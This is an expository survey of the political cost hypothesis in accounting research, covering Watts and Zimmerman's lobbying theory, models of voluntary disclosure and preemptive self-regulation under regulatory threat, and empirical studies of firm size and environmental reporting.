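# The political cost hypothesis: do firms disclose more when regulation threatens?

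## Political costs in accounting theory

The political cost hypothesis, which comes from accounting research, predicts that firms with more to lose from politics do more to protect themselves, including through what they report. Political costs are the losses that government action, or pressure for it, imposes on a firm, such as taxes, regulation, a forced break-up and the money spent opposing them. The hypothesis dates from the 1970s, when researchers applied it to profit figures. They later applied it to environmental reporting, where it implies that large and conspicuous firms publish more about their environmental conduct when a law threatens them. The same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence, several of which published safety policies while California's legislature was debating bills to regulate them.

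The hypothesis belongs to positive accounting theory, a research programme that explains and predicts firms' accounting choices from the self-interest of the people involved. The theory is "positive" in the economist's sense that it aims to explain what managers do rather than prescribe how they should measure profit. In an early landmark, *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) set out to explain why managers lobby for some accounting standards and against others.

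### Why managers lobby over accounting rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting rules, invites comments before it adopts a standard. Companies respond even though a new standard changes how they report profit and usually leaves the underlying business alone. Saemann (1987) points out in *A Model of NYSE Firm Manager Position and Participation Choice* that research in this tradition also assumes investors see through a change in bookkeeping, so the share price does not move. Under that assumption, a manager has a reason to comment only if the reported figure affects the firm's cash or the manager's own pay through something other than the share price.

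Watts and Zimmerman named five factors that could give managers a reason to support or oppose an accounting standard: taxes, regulation, management compensation plans, bookkeeping costs and political costs. American tax law mostly follows its own rules, but a change in financial reporting can influence what Congress later does with those rules. Regulation matters most to utilities, because the commissions that set their prices start from accounting costs, and a lower reported profit helps a utility argue for a higher price. Compensation plans give managers a reason to prefer higher reported profit, since a bonus tied to profit shrinks when profit does. Bookkeeping costs are the expense of producing the figures a new standard requires.

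Political costs appear in that list separately from taxes and regulation. Taxes and regulation are burdens already in place, whose size depends on the accounts, while political costs are new burdens that politicians might impose. Watts and Zimmerman also counted as political costs the demands that labour unions make after a company reports a large profit. Later writers usually distinguish less sharply. Saemann, for example, treats taxes and regulation as costs that come from the "political sector", and that wider sense is now the common one.

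The argument starts from the government's power to move wealth from one group to another. Some voters would gain if the state nationalised, broke up or regulated an industry, so they press for such measures, and elected officials gain by proposing them. High reported profits make these measures easier to promote because the public associates such profits with monopoly. A firm that attracts less of this attention lowers the chance of a hostile measure, and so lowers its expected loss. Watts and Zimmerman mentioned several ways firms do this: "social responsibility campaigns in the media", lobbying the government, and choosing accounting methods that keep reported profit down.

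Some firms have more reason than others to avoid political costs. Political visibility is how likely a firm is to attract the attention of voters, politicians and regulators, and Watts and Zimmerman tied it to size. They compared two oil companies, Superior Oil, which had sales of $333 million in 1974, and Exxon, which had sales of $42 billion, about 126 times as much. They thought Exxon bore far heavier costs from antitrust enforcement, demands for corporate responsibility and similar pressures. They also expected political costs to grow faster than the firm itself, so that a very large company loses a larger share of its sales to them than a small one does. They offered the comparison as casual observation and did not estimate either company's political costs.

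Watts and Zimmerman used incentives to explain why politicians may not see through an accounting choice that investors can. An investor who works out that a fall in profit comes only from bookkeeping can buy the underpriced shares and keep the gain, and enough investors doing this will correct the price. A voter or legislator who does the same analysis gains very little, because the benefit of a better policy is spread over the whole public and one vote seldom decides anything. It is therefore reasonable for most people in politics to accept the headline profit without adjusting it. The political cost hypothesis, as applied to accounting, depends on this assumption, since a firm would gain nothing by reporting a lower profit to officials who added the difference back.

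For managers of a large firm, the political benefit of a lower reported profit outweighs the loss of bonuses, so they should favour a standard that reduces it. Managers of a small firm, which has little political exposure to reduce, should care more about their bonuses and the extra bookkeeping. Watts and Zimmerman therefore predicted that large firms whose reported profit would fall under a new standard would support it, and that all other firms would oppose it, provided that the extra bookkeeping cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

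### The test on price-level accounting

They found a test case in inflation accounting. In February 1974 the FASB issued a discussion memorandum, a document that sets out an issue neutrally and invites comments, on general price level accounting. This method restates old costs in current dollars. Suppose a company spreads the cost of a machine over ten years at $10 a year. If prices have doubled since it bought the machine, the restated charge is $20, and profit falls. Debt has the opposite effect, because inflation reduces the real value of what a company owes and the method counts the reduction as a gain. A company with much machinery and little debt would therefore tend to report a lower profit, and a heavy borrower a higher one.

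Watts and Zimmerman took the submissions of 53 companies. Thirty-four opposed the change, 18 supported it and one took no position that they could classify. They analysed regulated companies separately. For the remaining 34 companies, a statistical model based on their characteristics matched the stated position in 32 cases. Saemann sets out how those 34 divided:

| Expected effect on reported profit | Size of firm | Supported | Opposed |
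|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Large | 7 | 2 |
| Lower | Small | 1 | 16 |
| Higher | Large | 0 | 3 |
| Higher | Small | 1 | 4 |

Among firms that expected a lower profit, a split at least as lopsided as the one observed would occur about four times in 10,000 if size had no bearing on a firm's position. We can learn almost nothing about size from the firms that expected a higher profit, because only one of the eight supported the change.

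New bookkeeping is less of a burden for a large company than for a small one, so the seven large supporters may have minded the proposal less for reasons unrelated to politics. The three large firms that expected a higher profit and opposed the change are evidence against this explanation, but three firms are too few to settle the question.

The bigger problem is that Watts and Zimmerman tested their model on the same companies they had used to fit it. Saemann reports that McKee (1982) ran a fairer test, which left out one company at a time, fitted the model to the others and then predicted the missing company's position. On 30 submissions to the discussion memorandum, the original model was wrong 27 percent of the time. That is no better than guessing that all 34 of the unregulated companies above would oppose the change, which would have been wrong for nine of them, or 26 percent. McKee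 also tested the model on 80 submissions on the FASB's later exposure draft, a specific proposal on the same subject, and it was wrong 39 percent of the time. An extended version, which included how much and how erratically the method would change profit, was wrong less often on the memorandum (20 percent) but much more often on the draft (59 percent). McKee, Bell and Boatsman (1984) improved the statistical method and the measure of the effect on profit, but still found that the model performed unevenly across the two rounds of comment.

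Saemann concluded that the studies of price-level accounting, once corrected for their statistical weaknesses, do not support the model. This does not necessarily refute the theory. The restated figures would not have changed the main financial statements, so companies may have had little at stake, and size may be a poor measure of political visibility.

The theory did somewhat better at predicting which companies write to the FASB at all. Zmijewski and Hagerman (1981), also studying price-level accounting, compared the companies in the original study with a random sample and found that those which wrote in were larger. Three other supposed marks of political visibility (the riskiness of the shares, the concentration of the industry and its reliance on capital equipment) made no difference. Lasater (1982) examined both who wrote in and which side they took on a standard on interest costs.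 Pre-tax earnings, the stand-in for political costs, helped to predict whether a company took part but not which side it took. Debt relative to equity was the only single factor that predicted the side.

Saemann asked managers what they expected a 1985 proposal on pension accounting to cost them. Managers of larger firms expected higher political, labour and compliance costs, which is some of the better evidence that firm size measures political costs, as Watts and Zimmerman intended. Size was also related to whether managers supported or opposed the proposal. Their own cost estimates were not, which is awkward for a theory in which expected costs drive that choice.

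Some firms may lobby partly out of habit. *A test of the theory of management's preferences for accounting standards* (Pate, 1991) examined 230 companies during a dispute over how parent companies should account for their subsidiaries. Frequent lobbyists differed from occasional ones in their characteristics and in the positions they tended to take. Pate suggested that some firms have a policy of commenting even on standards that do not appear to affect them. The 1978 theory does not explain why such firms lobby. The evidence here suggests that size predicts fairly well which companies lobby on accounting standards, but predicts their positions much less reliably.

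### From profit figures to environmental reports

The 1978 test concerned companies' arguments about accounting for inflation, not the environment. Watts and Zimmerman listed social responsibility campaigns among the things firms do to keep politicians away, but did not test whether such campaigns work or whether large firms run more of them.

Later authors extended the political cost hypothesis to voluntary disclosure, meaning information that a firm publishes without a legal duty to do so. They reasoned that if large firms face higher political costs, and a show of responsibility reduces those costs, then large firms should publish more about their social and environmental conduct. The accounting scholar Markus Milne has objected that the original work gives this extension little support.

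The mechanism also changes when the argument is applied to pollution instead of profits. Reporting a lower profit helps a firm avoid attention, but publishing its emissions may attract attention it would otherwise have escaped. Disclosure lowers political costs only if it leaves readers less inclined to regulate, and the 1978 argument includes no reason to expect that. Economists have since built formal models of how voluntary action by firms might forestall regulation.

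Accounting scholars do not agree that positive accounting theory suits this question. Omran and El-Galfy (2014), in *Theoretical perspectives on corporate disclosure*, surveyed seven theories and found none that suits every situation. They thought positive accounting theory fitted companies that see their main responsibility as maximising profit. They preferred political economy theory, which places a firm's reports in their social and political setting, for companies that respond to government or public pressure for information about their social impact. The second group is close to the case considered here.

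### Two rival explanations

Legitimacy theory holds that firms disclose to appear to conform to society's expectations, especially when someone questions their conduct. O'Donovan (2000), who traces the idea to Dowling and Pfeffer (1975), adds that a company focuses on the groups it believes can affect its standing. A threatened law may prompt this effort, but so may an oil spill or hostile press coverage, even when no law has been proposed. In *Environmental disclosures in the annual report* (2002), O'Donovan wrote that much of the research treats legitimacy theory as one of the more probable explanations for the growth of environmental disclosure since the early 1980s. Even its supporters acknowledge problems with the theory. Deegan (2002), in *Introduction*, called it relatively under-developed as a theory of how managers behave, and Patten (2019), in *Seeking legitimacy*, described it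 as almost constantly under attack. It is also hard to separate from the political cost hypothesis, since a firm that fears regulation and a firm that fears disapproval may well publish the same report.

Voluntary disclosure theory holds that firms with good performance disclose it to distinguish themselves from worse performers. Investors who cannot tell a clean firm from a dirty one will value both as average, so the clean firm gains by publishing its record. Investors then think less of the firms that have not disclosed, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too. The process stops where the cost of disclosing exceeds the gain. Hummel and Schlick explain in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure* that this theory implies more disclosure by better performers, whereas legitimacy theory implies more by worse performers. Clarkson, Li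 and colleagues (2008) tested both predictions on 191 firms from the five most polluting American industries in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*. The better performers disclosed more, though voluntary disclosure theory could not explain some patterns in the data that looked like attempts to gain legitimacy.

All of these theories are consistent with large firms disclosing more than small ones. A regulatory threat, meaning a real chance that a costly new rule will be adopted, offers a sharper test because it can appear and disappear while a firm's size and environmental record stay much the same. If political costs drive disclosure, the firms with the most to lose from the rule should disclose more as the rule becomes more likely, and the extra disclosure should fade if the rule fails.

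## How disclosure could reduce the threat of regulation

A firm that faces a possible new rule must decide how much to publish before it knows whether the rule will pass. If it cares only about cost, it will choose the amount of disclosure, d, that minimises

p(d) × L(d) + c(d)

Here p(d) is the probability that the government adopts the rule, L(d) is the loss that the rule would cause the firm, and c(d) is the cost of disclosure. The firm's expected loss is p(d) times L(d). Both terms depend on d because disclosure may make the rule less likely or milder. The firm pays c(d) whether or not the rule passes.

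Suppose disclosure costs a firm $10 million and cuts the probability of a rule from 30 percent to 25 percent. A firm that would lose $1 billion under the rule discloses, because its expected loss falls by $50 million, from $300 million to $250 million. A firm that would lose $50 million stays silent, because its expected loss falls by only $2.5 million. Disclosure is worth the cost only for firms that would lose more than $200 million under the rule.

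The example explains why large firms might disclose more, but the incentive depends on how much a firm would lose from the particular rule. A giant software company may lose nothing from a limit on power-station emissions. The incentive also depends on how far disclosure lowers the probability that the rule passes, rather than how high that probability is, so a severe threat that firms cannot influence gives them no reason of this kind to disclose. If the rule had a 90 percent chance of passing and disclosure could only reduce that to 89 percent, the firm with $1 billion at stake would cut its expected loss by $10 million, just enough to cover the cost of disclosure.

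Most of the economic models concern cuts in pollution, and researchers have adapted only a few to disclosure. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses a formula much like the one above for a firm that cuts pollution before a law arrives. In the model, a regulator has to work to get a law through the legislature, for example by gathering evidence that the pollution needs regulating. Once the firm has made some cuts, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts less work into it and the probability of a law falls. The firm's early cuts count towards whatever the law later requires. A report on emissions does not count towards meeting a limit on emissions, which is why c(d) appears above as a separate cost.

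### Free-riding

Legislators usually regulate a whole industry, so the probability of a rule depends on what all its firms publish. Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $100 million each, and the first firm to disclose would spend $10 million to reduce the rule's probability by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $5 million to the firm and $45 million to its nine rivals. No firm has a reason to go first, although disclosure would reduce the industry's expected losses by $50 million. A single company facing the entire $1 billion loss would disclose. A firm's decision therefore depends on its share of the industry's losses as well as their size, and a firm that discloses little may be relying on a competitor that discloses more.

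Free-riding does not always prevent voluntary action. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that would face an emissions tax unless it met a collective target, and found that some firms still had an incentive to take part while the rest did not. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found a similar result for disclosure. Firms in their model disclose more when stricter disclosure rules threaten, mostly just enough to avoid the rules. In many cases this works only if some firms disclose more than others. They suggest that the difficulty of arranging this may be one reason why self-regulation fails.

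### Keeping citizens from organising

The best-known model of this kind is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). In the model, people who want a law must spend time and money learning about the problem, finding one another, agreeing on a demand and lobbying for it. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily making enough improvements that pushing for the rest is no longer worthwhile for citizens.

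A working paper of the same title, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), sets out the model in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to control voluntarily, and cannot reverse that choice. Citizens then decide whether to organise, and if they do, both sides spend money to influence the regulation. Finally, firms produce and sell their goods. Voluntary control makes citizens better off whether or not they organise, but it helps them more if they don't, because a campaign then has less to gain. Once firms control enough pollution that citizens are equally well off either way, they have no reason to control more.

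How much firms must do voluntarily depends on how much it costs citizens to organise. If the cost is very high, citizens won't organise anyway and firms need do nothing. As the cost falls, firms have to do more to dissuade them. If it falls far enough, dissuading citizens may cost firms more than lobbying against them, in which case firms make no voluntary effort and lobby instead.

Firms in the working paper's model can still prevent a law without coordinating, but in fewer situations than if they coordinate. Each firm will contribute if its own contribution decides whether citizens stay out. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Arora and Cason that found more voluntary action in industries that are not dominated by a few firms, although one might expect industries with many small firms to do worst. They suggest that having more firms may also change how strict the threatened law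 is.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, examined what happens as a law becomes more likely to pass. In the simpler version of their model, one environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law that would cut pollution by 0.5 units. If it campaigns, the law passes with probability ρ. If the industry has already cut V units, the group can gain only 0.5 − V, so it does not campaign if ρ × (0.5 − V) is no more than the cost of the campaign. Cutting V units costs the industry V². The table applies their formulas to a campaign that costs 0.05, with all amounts in arbitrary units.

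| Chance that a proposed law passes | Voluntary cut needed to keep the group out | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of making no cut | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No cut; the group stays out anyway |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Cuts voluntarily |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | No cut; risks the law |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Cuts voluntarily |

When the law is unlikely, a modest cut is enough to keep the group from campaigning for it. When the law is almost certain, the industry would have to make nearly the whole cut anyway, and it can make a slightly smaller one by acting first. When the chance of the law is even, the industry does better to do nothing, which costs 0.125 on average, because heading off the law costs 0.16 and obeying it costs 0.25. Lyon and Maxwell therefore thought that an industry might act early in the life of an issue, stop,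 and act again as a law approaches. Uncertainty about the cost of a campaign can also raise or lower the industry's voluntary cut, which rose from 0.32 to 0.37 in one of their simulations and fell from 0.45 to 0.39 in another.

The theory does not imply the simple version of the political cost hypothesis, in which firms always take more voluntary action when a rule becomes more likely. Because the theory allows voluntary action to rise or fall, it is hard to refute unless a researcher can also measure how costly a campaign would be and how likely it is to succeed.

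### The test on toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on toxic chemicals. From 1987, American factories above a certain size had to report their releases of more than 400 chemicals, and the government published the first figures in 1989. Many of the chemicals were otherwise unregulated at the time, including the seventeen in the 1998 paper, whose total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

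Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation in each state. Members care about pollution and already belong to an organisation, so they should find it easier than other people to campaign for a law. The researchers found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their toxic releases.

Group membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of a law, since the same people can also boycott a company, sue it or embarrass it in the local press. Membership may also be partly a result of low pollution, because people who value a clean environment may choose to live in cleaner states. The 1998 paper allowed for this second problem statistically. A more basic limitation is that the study measured pollution, and the law obliged factories to report their releases, so the results cannot show whether firms volunteer information when regulation threatens.

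Voluntary disclosure can most easily reduce the threat of regulation when the threatened rule would itself require disclosure, as in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model. Firms that publish voluntarily then supply part of what the rule's supporters want. If the rule would limit pollution instead, a report doesn't make the air cleaner, so it can weaken support for the rule only by changing what supporters believe about the industry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested experimentally whether modest voluntary measures reduce the demand for stricter law.

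### Selective disclosure and the risk of exposure

A firm that wants to change beliefs has an obvious reason to publish only its good news. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) gives the example of a voluntary US Department of Energy programme that let electricity companies report greenhouse gas reductions from individual projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and the emissions of companies outside the programme fell. Companies that need something from the government may be especially likely to report selectively. *Brownwashing*, a University of Michigan summary of a study that Lyon worked on, reports that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate their environmental record.

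Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model when a firm benefits from selective reporting. The firm has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager, who wants to keep the firm's market value high, may or may not learn the results before reporting. He can withhold a result but cannot invent one. If he announces one success and does not mention the other activity, an activist investigates. The activist may uncover a failure the manager knew about and punish the firm, perhaps with a boycott.

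The risk of punishment affects a manager only if he knows of one success and one failure. He can report both, report only the success or report nothing. What he does depends on what outsiders already expect:

- A firm with a poor reputation reports both, provided that exposure is a real risk. The success is a pleasant surprise, and investors had assumed the failure anyway.
- A firm with a very good reputation reports nothing. Investors expected the success, so announcing it brings little gain and invites an investigation.
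- A firm in between reports only the success, as long as the expected penalty is not too high.

Selective reporting disappears once the expected penalty equals the most the firm could gain from it. If that gain is $100 million and the activist has a one-in-four chance of exposing and punishing the firm, a penalty of $400 million is enough. Firms then either report everything or say nothing, depending partly on how much managers know. If managers learn half of their results in time, firms whose activities succeed more than two-thirds of the time stay silent. That threshold rises to about 91 percent if managers learn 90 percent of their results, because investors no longer believe that a silent manager does not know them.

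In Lyon and Maxwell's model, pressure makes well-informed firms with poor environmental records disclose more and poorly informed firms with good records disclose less. These effects could cancel out, so an average across all firms could show no effect. The model also gives no simple relationship between environmental performance and disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as a reason why Clarkson and colleagues found that cleaner firms disclosed more, while other researchers found that dirtier firms did.

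In the model, activists impose the penalty, which lowers the firm's market value. In politics, the penalty would be a law that becomes more likely or harsher after the firm's omission is discovered. A firm with much to lose from the law would have a stronger reason to publish, but it would also lose more if it published carelessly and the omission was exposed.

### Why a threatened firm might stay silent

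Disclosure could also increase the chance of a rule. Suppose that a report on emissions raises the probability from 30 percent to 32 percent. Before counting the cost of the report, this adds $20 million to the expected loss of the firm that would lose $1 billion, but only $1 million to that of the firm that would lose $50 million. The more a firm could lose from the rule, the more disclosure can help or hurt it. If reports strengthen the case for regulation, the most exposed firms therefore have the most reason not to disclose.

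There is good reason to think that reports sometimes help the case for regulation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to show legislators that the pollution is a problem and that a law would not harm the firm too much. A detailed voluntary report could supply much of that evidence free of charge. Such a report also makes it difficult for an industry to argue later that measuring its emissions would be impossible or ruinously expensive.

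Publicity can also provoke critics. Lyon and Maxwell contrast BP, which frequently advertised its efforts on global warming, with Exxon, which publicly doubted climate change for years. Activists denounced BP at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg and gave Exxon less attention. Two companies are weak evidence, but Lyon and Maxwell also cite interviews in which many managers worried that people would see publicity about good works as self-serving.

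Protecting commercial secrets is another reason not to disclose. Emissions figures for a single plant could help a competitor estimate how much the plant produces or which process it uses. The cost of helping competitors in this way is part of c(d), and it may far exceed the cost of collecting and printing the figures.

Disclosure can also create legal liability. Johnston (2005), in *Signaling Social Responsibility*, argued that lawsuits over false claims of good conduct would be valuable mainly because discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over relevant information, could reveal facts about a company's practices that only the company knew. This would benefit the public, but it is a risk to any firm considering a glowing report. Johnston also noted that investors know little about the regulatory risks of individual companies, so bad news can cause a disproportionate fall in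 the share price. Managers have an incentive to hide such news where the authorities rarely enforce disclosure rules, as he thought was true of American securities regulation.

Some firms go further and avoid creating the information. Lyon and Maxwell cite Delmas (2000), who found that many American firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, because they wanted to limit public access to information about their performance.

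### Preventing a law, shaping it or preparing for it

A firm that publishes more while a bill is under debate may not be trying to stop the bill. In the formula, prevention works through p. A firm can also try to shape the law, which works through L. If the firm with $1 billion at stake cannot change the 30 percent chance of a rule but can persuade legislators to adopt a version that would cost it $900 million, its expected loss falls by $30 million. Both strategies count as preemption by firms, a term economists use for voluntary action meant to prevent, delay or weaken regulation. (In American law, preemption means something else, the overriding of state law by federal law.)

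Governments sometimes invite firms to help shape the regulatory outcome. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which polluters take part to avoid possible legislation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's version, the firm can cut some pollution before the negotiations begin. The regulator then has less to gain from legislation, which weakens its threat, so the two sides settle on a lower target than they otherwise would. The firm makes this early cut only if the regulator is a strong negotiator, because a weak one would concede most of the gains anyway.

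A firm that is sure a reporting rule will pass may start disclosing early for a different reason, to test its systems and train its staff. It gains nothing from influencing the law, so the political cost hypothesis is not needed to explain its early disclosure. Early compliance should closely follow the text of the bill, increase as passage becomes certain and continue after the law takes effect. Disclosure meant to prevent the law should come while legislators are still undecided, and need not resemble what the bill would require. Disclosure meant to shape the law makes most sense before its details are final, especially if a firm hopes legislators will adopt its own format as the standard.

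A few firms may even want tighter regulation because it would cost their competitors more. Innes and Sam (2008) list encouraging such regulation as one of several motives for voluntary environmental action, along with avoiding liability, boycotts or frequent inspections. A rise in disclosure during a legislative debate could reflect any of these motives.

### Telling the hypothesis from its rivals

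The political cost hypothesis differs from legitimacy theory and voluntary disclosure theory on four points that researchers can observe.

| | Political cost hypothesis | Legitimacy theory | Voluntary disclosure theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When disclosure rises | When a costly rule becomes a real prospect | When people question the firm's conduct, with or without a bill | When the firm has good results that investors want to know about |
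| Which firms respond most | Those with most to lose from the rule | Those whose public standing is most in doubt | Those with the best performance |
| Topic | The subject of the rule | The subject of the criticism | Whatever the firm does well |
| After the threat recedes | Falls | Stays high while criticism continues | Changes little while investors remain interested |

If firms disclose more when a bill is proposed, that timing alone is weak evidence that they are responding to the threat of regulation, because the event that prompted the bill, such as an oil spill, may also have damaged the industry's reputation. It is more informative to compare firms that the bill would affect with firms that it wouldn't. Suppose a bill would apply only to factories above a certain size. A firm whose factory is just above the limit probably has a similar reputation to one whose factory is just below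 it, but only the first firm stands to lose if the bill passes. If only that firm begins to disclose more, the difference is hard to explain with legitimacy theory.

A threatened rule can also make investors want information. A proposed carbon tax, for example, makes a company's emissions relevant to its future profits. Low emitters then have a reason to publish their figures, even if they have no hope of influencing the tax. More disclosure after the proposal is therefore consistent with both voluntary disclosure theory and the political cost hypothesis, so it is useful to check whether it came from heavy or light emitters. Johnston predicted that once regulators or campaigners single out a type of firm, all firms of that type will issue reports, whether they perform well or badly. That pattern would suggest that pressure rather than superior performance prompted the reports, but it would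 not show whether the firms feared a law or public disapproval.

The topic of a disclosure helps show whether firms are responding to the threat of regulation. A climate bill gives firms a reason to publish more about emissions, but little reason to publish more about workplace safety. If disclosure on both topics increases together, the cause is more likely to be a general concern for reputation or a trend toward longer reports.

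Few explanations other than political costs predict that firms will disclose less when a bill fails but public criticism continues. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the drop may be small. Much of the cost of reporting comes from setting up the systems, and a firm that has already paid for them can continue cheaply. Stopping may also attract the attention that the firm wanted to avoid. A drop in disclosure after a bill fails is therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis than continued disclosure is against it.

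## Comparisons of large and small firms

The commonest test of the hypothesis on social and environmental reporting compares many firms in a single year. A researcher collects their annual reports and scores how much each one contains about matters such as pollution, employees and the community. The researcher then runs a regression, which estimates how the score varies with one characteristic of a firm while holding the others constant. A simple version is

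disclosure = a + b × log(size) + c × industry + d × profitability + error

Size can mean sales, assets or market value. Researchers usually take its logarithm because a few firms are far larger than the rest. On this scale, going from $100 million of sales to $1 billion counts as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the score is a count of sentences, the logarithm is to base ten and b is 8, then a firm publishes about eight more sentences than an equally profitable firm in the same industry with a tenth of its sales. Researchers have often read a positive b as support for the political cost hypothesis, because they take size as a measure of political visibility.

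Scoring disclosure takes a good deal of judgement. Toms (2008), in *Asymmetric Response*, counted sentences in the annual reports of 125 oil and gas, chemical and transport companies for the year 2000. Three people first coded trial reports in two rounds, and the rules changed as they found disagreements about what counted as social disclosure. A count also gives a boast the same weight as an admission of the same length. Hutomo (1995), in *Voluntary environmental disclosure by Australian listed mineral mining companies*, therefore scored the 1993 reports of 104 mining companies in three ways: by word count, by a checklist of items, and by the same checklist with more weight on the more important items. Company characteristics explained the unweighted checklist scores best, so the choice of score can affect how well a theory appears to do.

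### What the comparisons found

Belkaoui and Karpik (1989), in *Determinants of the Corporate Decision to Disclose Social Information*, proposed that disclosure depends on a firm's social performance, political visibility, finances and economic performance. They measured visibility by size, the riskiness of the shares and reliance on capital equipment. Political visibility and social performance explained disclosure best. The political cost hypothesis makes no particular prediction about social performance, whereas both rival theories predict that it affects disclosure, though in opposite directions.

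Ness and Mirza (1991) found that oil companies disclosed more about the environment in their annual reports than other leading British companies did. Oil companies are an obvious target for politicians, so later writers could explain this result with the political cost hypothesis. Ness and Mirza started from agency theory, which concerns managers who run a firm on its owners' behalf but also pursue their own interests. According to Toms's summary, they argued that managers will emphasise social and environmental performance once shareholders become aware of its effects. Oil companies also have more to explain than most companies because they spill oil.

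Deegan and Gordon (1996) reviewed Australian annual reports for 1991 and found that disclosure had grown since 1980 from a very low level. Mathews, in *The Development of Social and Environmental Accounting Research 1995-2000*, reports that the average disclosure in 1991 was 186 words long and that the disclosures were self-congratulatory. Firms in environmentally sensitive industries disclosed more, but larger firms disclosed more than smaller ones only within some of those industries.

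This last result fits the political cost hypothesis better than a uniform effect of size would. A large bank may be as well known as a large mining company, but it has much less to lose from a law on mine waste. But the result is just as easy to explain without politics. A large mine disturbs more land than a small one and so has more to report, while a large bank has little more pollution to report than a small one.

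Hackston and Milne (1996), in *Some determinants of social and environmental disclosures in New Zealand companies*, measured disclosure in the reports of 47 large listed companies by counting both pages and sentences. The two measures agreed closely. Larger companies disclosed more, as did companies in certain industries, which matched earlier American results. Disclosure was not related to current or earlier profitability.

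The result on profitability does not fit the hypothesis well. In the 1978 argument, high reported profits attract politicians' attention, so unusually profitable firms should work hardest at looking responsible. A defender could answer that voters notice a profit of $10 billion but give little attention to the rate of return behind it. Total profit rises with size, so the measured effect of size may include an effect of profit, though a regression of this kind cannot show that it does.

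Other comparisons also found differences by size and industry. Mathews reports that Adams and colleagues (1998) examined 150 annual reports from six European countries and found that the largest companies were more likely to disclose social information of every type. But size alone is plainly not enough to make a company disclose. Kreuze and colleagues (1996) surveyed the reports of 645 large American companies and found that 73 percent did not discuss environmental issues. Half of the companies in energy, steel, chemicals, paper and utilities disclosed something, compared with 21 percent of those in other industries.

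### What else size measures

A large firm has more money and staff to spare, and an environmental report costs it proportionally less. Bowen (2001), in *Does size matter?*, tried to separate the effect of these resources from that of visibility by interviewing managers and surveying the operating units of British firms. She found that visibility and spare resources together accounted for much of what earlier researchers had credited to size. High visibility led large firms to declare environmental strategies publicly, but whether a particular plant then acted depended more on that plant's own resources and visibility. These findings give some support to the idea that visible firms disclose more, but they also suggest that disclosure should not be treated as a measure of what firms do.

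Large firms also receive more press coverage. Brown and Deegan (1998) followed nine Australian industries from 1981 to 1994 and found that annual reports contained more environmental disclosure when the media paid more attention, with significant results in five of the nine. They interpreted this as evidence for legitimacy theory. But press coverage can alarm legislators as well as the public, so it is a plausible channel for political costs too. Mathews notes that Brown and Deegan could not account for delays between coverage and disclosure, or match individual stories to passages in the reports.

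Investors may also create demand for disclosure, since a large company usually has more of them, in more places. Hackston and Milne found tentative evidence that New Zealand companies also listed on a foreign exchange disclosed more. Toms likewise concluded that accountability to stock markets helped determine what companies disclosed. It is less clear how much investors care about narrative social disclosures. In an experiment by Milne and Chan (1999), participants from accounting and finance largely ignored them, shifting at most 15 percent of the money they were allocating in response.

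Large firms may disclose more mainly because they have more to report. A company with forty factories has more emissions, accidents, employees and charitable donations to write about than a company with one. This explanation fits the finding that the largest European companies disclosed more of every type of social information. If they were responding to a particular regulatory threat, the extra disclosure would probably concentrate on the subject of the threatened rule. As a check, Toms divided the number of sentences by the number of pages, which adjusts for large companies' longer reports but not for how much they have to report.

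Researchers have looked for better measures of political visibility. Panchapakesan and McKinnon (1992), in *Proxies for Political Visibility*, examined how several possible measures are related. Such comparisons are useful because two measures that rank firms very differently cannot both be good measures of the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence, since press mentions, number of employees and market share may agree simply because they all grow with the firm. Lemon and Cahan later used alternative measures of visibility in a study of a New Zealand environmental law.

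Toms tried to measure who could put pressure on a company. His model included the number of countries where it operated, the number of foreign exchanges that listed its shares, and the political risk it faced in those countries. If managers felt equally responsible to everyone their company affected, disclosure should have risen with the number of countries. He concluded that it depended on stock markets, the lobbying power of the public at home and political risk, rather than on the company's impact in the countries where it operated. Companies that respond to whoever can harm them behave roughly as the political cost hypothesis predicts. But some of this pressure may come from shareholders worried about, say, a coup abroad, who don't threaten the firm with regulation as voters demanding a law at home do.

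### Milne's criticism

Markus Milne, who co-wrote the New Zealand study, later attacked the whole attempt to explain social disclosure by political costs. His *Positive Accounting Theory, Political Costs and Social Disclosure Analyses* (2002) re-examined the basis for that explanation, a passing mention by Watts and Zimmerman of social responsibility campaigns in the media. He argued that they probably meant advocacy advertising, in which a company pays to publicize its views on public issues. Mobil, for example, regularly bought space for such messages in the *New York Times* during the 1970s. Annual reports go mainly to shareholders, and a couple of hundred words near the back of one seem unlikely to calm angry voters.

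Milne may well be right about the phrase, but firms might use annual reports to hold off regulation whether or not anyone had this in mind in 1978. Shareholders are also not the only people who read the reports. Hutomo describes a survey by Tilt (1994) of 59 Australian social and environmental pressure groups, the kind of groups that campaign for laws. They considered the annual report the most credible place for a company to disclose social and environmental information. However, they also thought that legislation or standards were needed to make companies disclose, so voluntary reports had not persuaded them that rules were unnecessary.

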